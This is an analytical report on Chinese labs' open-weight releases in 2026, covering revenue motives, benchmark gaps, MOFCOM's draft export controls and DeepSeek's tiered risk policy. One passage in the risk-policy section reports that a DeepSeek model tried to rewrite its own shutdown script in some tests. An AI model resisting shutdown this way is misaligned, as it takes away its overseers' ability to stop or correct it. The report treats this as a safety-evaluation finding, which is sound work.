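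The start-ups face different financial pressures. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list there after demand for K3 helped bring its annual recurring revenue to $300 million. 快科技 describes Chinese labs as short of funding and computing power. But Moonshot found a way to earn money from hosting companies while keeping its weights open, so financial pressure alone does not force a lab to close its weights.

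Chinese labs have always differed in their policies on open weights. In 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, offered its main Doubao models only as a hosted service, while the search company Baidu, which had long defended closed models, published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 family.

Private sales would be the best way to tell whether a company is withholding weights for money or under state orders. If the motive is money, the company should be willing to license the weights to a foreign bank, for the right price, to run on the bank's own servers, whereas a company under state orders would have to refuse at any price, even if it sold the same arrangement to customers in China. Shareholder reports could also help, because Alibaba and Zhipu are listed companies and would find it difficult to leave an order that stopped them from releasing a major product out of their account of business risks.

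State pressure can be informal, so the absence of a published order proves little. But Webster points out that Beijing can stop a release, by law or otherwise, so it evidently did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

### Use abroad and the gap to closed models

These models are widely used outside China, though the available numbers are rough. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) page on Hugging Face lists about 220,000 downloads for K2 Thinking soon after its release that November, more than twice as many as for the original K2. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files over the previous 30 days, so an automated system that fetches a model repeatedly can add many downloads. The count also excludes people who use a model through a hosting company, who are probably the majority for models this large.

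Distributors are a better sign of commercial interest. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. Dell lists K3 for customers who want to run it on Dell's own servers.

How far the best open models trail closed ones depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 at its launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. However, K3.1 Pro was still available only as a hosted service on launch day, and closed models have had more than a month since to improve.

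The gap is wider in real use. Agent Arena measures how models do on long tasks that people give them, using signs such as whether users confirm that the job is done, complain or correct the model, and whether commands fail. It uses randomised comparisons to estimate how much better each model does than average. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above average over more than 17,500 sessions, compared with 0.9% for K3. It ranked first among open models but 13th overall.

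The labs' own charts are less reliable. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In Alibaba's chart for Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 leads Opus 5.5 by 67.2% to 59.6%. The two companies' scores for Opus 5.5 differ by almost seven points, enough to change which model ranks higher, probably because they ran it with different software or settings.

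The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model it had evaluated, and estimated that its hacking skills were about four months behind the American frontier. In a separate test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

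## How Beijing and DeepSeek began to set conditions on releasing weights in 2026

In late 2026, the Chinese government and DeepSeek each set out conditions for publishing weights. The government's October draft would treat the strongest models as technology exports, but open releases would get a licence almost automatically. DeepSeek's December policy requires an internal committee to approve the release of the company's most capable models.

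### The July talks and Xi's speech

On 21 July the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were consulting AI and chip companies on tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the start of the talks to June. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) led the talks, and the state planning agency took part, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials had not decided on any of the options, which ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

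Keeping the best models at home roughly matches the securitization forecast. But four days before the Financial Times report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that the open releases would continue.

Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi put openness first among his four views on developing AI, but his second was "security and controllability", and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national AI plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general, years before today's language models. Webster concludes that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled the balance between them. The closed-door talks fit that conclusion well.

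Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would turn officials against open weights. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so anyone who used a model to organise a protest would still be easy to trace. Running the best models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Webster finds cyberattacks on China a more plausible trigger. He cites a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, which British and American government evaluators had published in July, and which found that top Chinese models were still significantly behind. That would help explain why Beijing let Moonshot publish K3. But the reason did not hold for long, since the American evaluators later put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the frontier.

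### What the October draft covers

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, or 商务部) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (Announcement 48; 商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

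A company may not export a prohibited technology, but it can apply for a licence to export a restricted one. The prohibited AI items include technology for generating malicious code, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. They also include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. A model trained on "important data", one category lower, would be restricted.

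Most flagships would come under the catalogue in another way, through the restricted item for core model technology. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, lists three tests for it. A model has to meet only one of them:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOPs, or arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

The first limit is high by the standards of DeepSeek's earlier models. A common estimate of training computation is

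training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 reflects how training works. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and in about four more while the training software works out how to adjust it. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

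6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the limit. Even Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ this way, almost eleven times as many as V3 used. The estimate leaves out the compute needed for attention over long texts, and labs now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after the main training run, so newer models may be closer to the limit than this suggests.

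More models meet the size test. Rong notes that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. All of DeepSeek's published models are smaller.

The ranking test could apply to a model of any size. Rong places DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the global top ten, although it has only 1.6 trillion parameters. V4.1-Flash is about a third as large and did better than V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own benchmarks, so it may qualify too. As training methods improve, small models keep outperforming older large ones, and fixed limits on size or computation don't cover them.

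But leaderboards differ on which models are in the top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on Artificial Analysis but 13th on Agent Arena. A model can also drop out of the top ten because competitors release better ones, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The ranking test therefore seems better suited to protecting a technological lead than to preventing misuse. A MOFCOM spokesperson's promise to take outdated technologies off the list supports this reading. The item on malicious code has a much clearer safety purpose, and it matches the risk that Webster had thought most likely to worry Beijing.

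A model that falls below all three limits might still involve restricted agent technology. According to Rong, that item covers planning systems that can split a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete the steps with 90% success. It also covers systems that work with 200 or more outside tools and pick the right one at least 90% of the time. Rong expects the work agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to come close to these limits.

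### Open releases under the draft

The draft leaves labs a lot of room to release open weights. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper. The spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open releases, so a company could in practice export as soon as it had filed. Hosted access needs no licence, because the ministry does not count API calls, apps or websites as exports of the model.

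Private installations abroad would face more control than published weights or a Chinese company's own cloud abroad. To put a restricted, unpublished model on a foreign bank's servers, Alibaba would need an export licence, and the automatic kind is meant for lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud. If Alibaba published the same weights worldwide, the licence would be automatic. Such a rule would do little to keep the model out of American hands, so officials may have wanted to stop private transfers of technology while sparing the open models that had won China so many users.

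Rong's account of the draft's origins supports this. He traces the draft partly to a dispute over the sale of Manus to Meta, which did not involve open weights. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August.

The protection for open releases probably has one gap. An automatic licence helps only with restricted technology, because prohibited technology cannot be licensed. A lab that had trained a model on core data would presumably have no legal way to publish it.

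The licensing rules are still a draft, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The duty also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether it applies to them, and those that register must state the recipient, destination, use and expected price on the form. These details fit an ordinary sale better than a release of open weights, which has no particular recipient or destination and a price of zero.

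Labs have evidently still registered open releases. *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian 玉渊谭天, 2026) reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had registered and had completed their open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) identifies Yuyuan Tantian as a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

The account did not name the models. DeepSeek's only general-purpose release between the announcement and that report was V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. If this was the model, registration took a day at most. DeepSeek would also have registered a model with barely a quarter of the parameter count set by the size test, perhaps because of the ranking test or out of caution.

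Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because, at 2.8 trillion parameters, it is clearly over the limit. Moonshot launched it a week after the duty took effect and published the weights at about the time it had promised. The company is unlikely to have set a public deadline if it expected trouble from the ministry.

The consultation closed on 15 November. News coverage of DeepSeek's risk policy in early December did not mention a final catalogue, so the ministries had probably not issued one. If so, companies still have to register, but the new licence requirement does not yet apply.

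### A formality or a switch

Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, presents the rules as a light formality. Officials began drafting them in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Dacheng firm, took part in the discussions. They told the account that the limits on some AI technologies had changed since the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Companies now wanted clearer practical guidance. The account has every reason to be reassuring, but the draft is in fact much milder than the strictest option reported in July.

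Catherine Thorbecke is less relaxed in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is showing it can shut off open models, though it is not doing so now. The automatic licence depends on officials keeping open releases among the favoured cases. If they dropped them, every new model above one of the limits would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse or be slow to grant.

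Beijing could already stop a release before October, as Webster points out, but it now has a regular procedure. MOFCOM gets advance notice of important releases, and a lab that publishes without registering risks breaking the law. Under the exit decree, the people responsible could also be banned from leaving China.

The evidence so far suggests that registration is a formality, since no known release has stalled over it. But the procedure is only seven weeks old, and the labs have published nothing in that time that would have alarmed officials much. It will matter when a lab wants to release a model that officials think is dangerous, because they will receive the registration form before the weights go online.

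### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from very capable models. The company repeats its commitment to open weights but now approves hosted access and the publication of weights separately, so it can approve a model for its API without approving the weights for download.

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews, the result puts the model in one of three tiers.

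| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Analysis of "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

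A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. If a model comes too close to one, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The tiers mostly measure how much danger a release would add. If attackers can already download a model that is better at hacking, releasing a weaker one changes little. This makes sense, but it means that another lab's carelessness can lower DeepSeek's standard. A DeepSeek model that is slightly better at hacking than any open model would be in L2. If Zhipu then published a stronger open model, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 for cyberattacks, even though it hadn't changed.

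L2 is likely to be common for DeepSeek's flagships, because a lab competing to lead open models will often match the best of them in at least one area, so the ethics committee should have regular work. The committee has at least seven members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The teams that evaluate a model must be independent of the teams that manage its release.

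DeepSeek also tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

The policy leaves much to judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins for L3 models. Liu Xiaojie (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

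### State pressure or the company's own judgement

The policy's timing and content suggest some state influence. DeepSeek published it less than three weeks after the consultation on Announcement 48 closed, and both documents compare a model with the best in the world. The committee also looks like a response to regulation, since China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology already called for such committees, with at least seven members.

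The content of DeepSeek's conditions points more towards safety than towards keeping models from the Americans. A model that fails DeepSeek's tests stays closed to everyone, whereas an official who only wanted to keep it from the Americans could still let Chinese companies use it. Nothing in the reported tiers depends on a user's nationality. The tests without filters also address a problem specific to open weights, which MOFCOM's limits on size, computation and rank do not address.

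Some of the pressure may come from Europe. "Systemic risk" is a term in the European Union's AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for the largest general-purpose models, published in 2025, lists almost the same four risks. A Chinese company with many European users has good reason to write a policy that European regulators will recognise. DeepSeek also drew on safety work in China, taking its red-line categories partly from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

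DeepSeek probably had safety reasons of its own, and regulation made it more urgent to write them down. The policy will also make future decisions to withhold weights harder to interpret. DeepSeek has promised to explain in each model card which risks it assessed and why it published the weights. A model that it withholds may come with no such explanation, and outsiders could find it hard to tell whether the model failed a safety test or an official quietly asked DeepSeek to withhold it. V4.1-Pro, if DeepSeek launches it, may be the first flagship model for which this problem arises.
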